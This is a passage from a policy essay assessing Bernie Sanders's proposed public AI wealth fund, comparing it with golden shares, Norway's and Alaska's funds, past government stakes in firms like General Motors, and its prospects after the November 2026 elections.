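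A golden share avoids some of these problems because it pays nothing, and its holder therefore doesn't lose money by vetoing a decision. A law could create one for each frontier developer, limit it to decisions such as training a more dangerous model, and let a court review every veto. It would work much like the power to block models that Amodei has asked for, and a president could abuse it in the same ways.

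### One owner for every competitor

The American Action Forum also worries that a single owner with one set of goals would make competing AI companies behave alike. It says common ownership is "generally illegal", which is too strong. American law limits when one person can serve on the boards of competing companies, but index funds such as Vanguard's legally own large stakes in whole industries. Some economists have found that this shared ownership raised American air fares, but others dispute the finding.

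A shared owner could be an advantage for safety, because an owner with half of every developer might be able to impose the common rule that Gan's model supports. But Sanders's bill may prevent this, because it forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct. Congress would have to make an exception for safety.

### Norway and Alaska

Sanders presents the Norwegian and Alaskan funds as precedents for his own, but neither of those funds controls the companies it invests in. Norway's oil fund, worth about $2 trillion, may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any company. The fund invests only outside Norway, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies the fund invests in. It votes at nearly every shareholder meeting and publishes its votes in advance. In November 2025 the fund voted against Musk's pay package at Tesla, but more than three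 quarters of the votes were in favour.

Even small stakes can affect a government's judgement. That same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical divestment rules after the government warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

The Norwegian state's 67% stake in Equinor, the country's main oil company, is closer to Sanders's plan. Norwegian courts and elections still work, and the country has moved its Equinor shares out of the ministry that oversees oil policy. A large public stake in a powerful company is therefore compatible with democracy, at least where institutions are strong and separate officials handle ownership and regulation.

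The Alaska Permanent Fund holds more than $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It invests oil revenue broadly, so it doesn't depend on any single industry, whereas Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. Alaska's yearly payment fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The drop was partly a political choice. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. Under Sanders's bill, Congress would also have to approve each year's payout and could spend the money on health care or housing instead.

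DeHaven objects to the comparison mainly because Norway and Alaska used revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and conversations. This is a reasonable argument for a public claim on the models, but a weaker one for public ownership of half of a chip maker or a robotics company. The companies would also argue in court that the tax is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

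### What governments have done with their shares

Opponents of state ownership can cite many past cases. The British government took over the carmaker British Leyland in 1975, largely to save jobs, and spent billions of pounds on it before selling it in 1988. By then its share of the British car market had fallen from about a third to about 15%. In 2009 the US government took 61% of General Motors. The government promised to stay out of the company's daily business, but within weeks Congressman Barney Frank persuaded General Motors to postpone closing a parts warehouse in his state. Taxpayers lost more than $10 billion on the shares.

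These examples are limited because both governments bought companies that were already failing. The rescue of General Motors also saved many jobs, and the government sold its last shares within five years. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, which has become the world's largest maker of airliners. The record supports the worry that politicians will use state ownership to benefit their own districts, but it doesn't show that state ownership ruins companies.

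There is less evidence that small public stakes give the public a say. For decades, presidents appointed three of Comsat's directors, with little sign that it mattered. Supporters think critics count only the money. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) say these deals can also bring "civic dividends". Sanders wants the public to be able to say no to the companies, and he dismissed a 5% share as a way to "buy off the public". The Intel deal supports his view, because it made the government a large shareholder but required it to vote with management.

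### After the November elections

Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The new Democratic majority is too small to pass it by the usual procedure. The Senate can pass some tax laws by simple majority, but that procedure would probably exclude the provisions giving the commission votes and board seats. Trump could also veto the bill. He likes the idea of public stakes, but this bill would put them under commissioners he couldn't freely dismiss.

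Sanders has put other proposals first since the election. In *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*, he called for a 5% wealth tax on billionaires to fund a $12,000 payment to a working-class family of four. This would give people income without making the government a shareholder. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reports that he called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in December. He also plans to reintroduce a bill to pause advanced AI development, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

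The government's existing stakes are likely to get more attention in 2027. DeHaven expects the new Congress to investigate them, and Democrats have already requested documents on several mining deals to find out whether the shares have influenced permits and who would bear the losses. The Intel agreement has allowed the government to sell its shares in a broad public offering since August 2026, so Congress could pass a law requiring such a sale.
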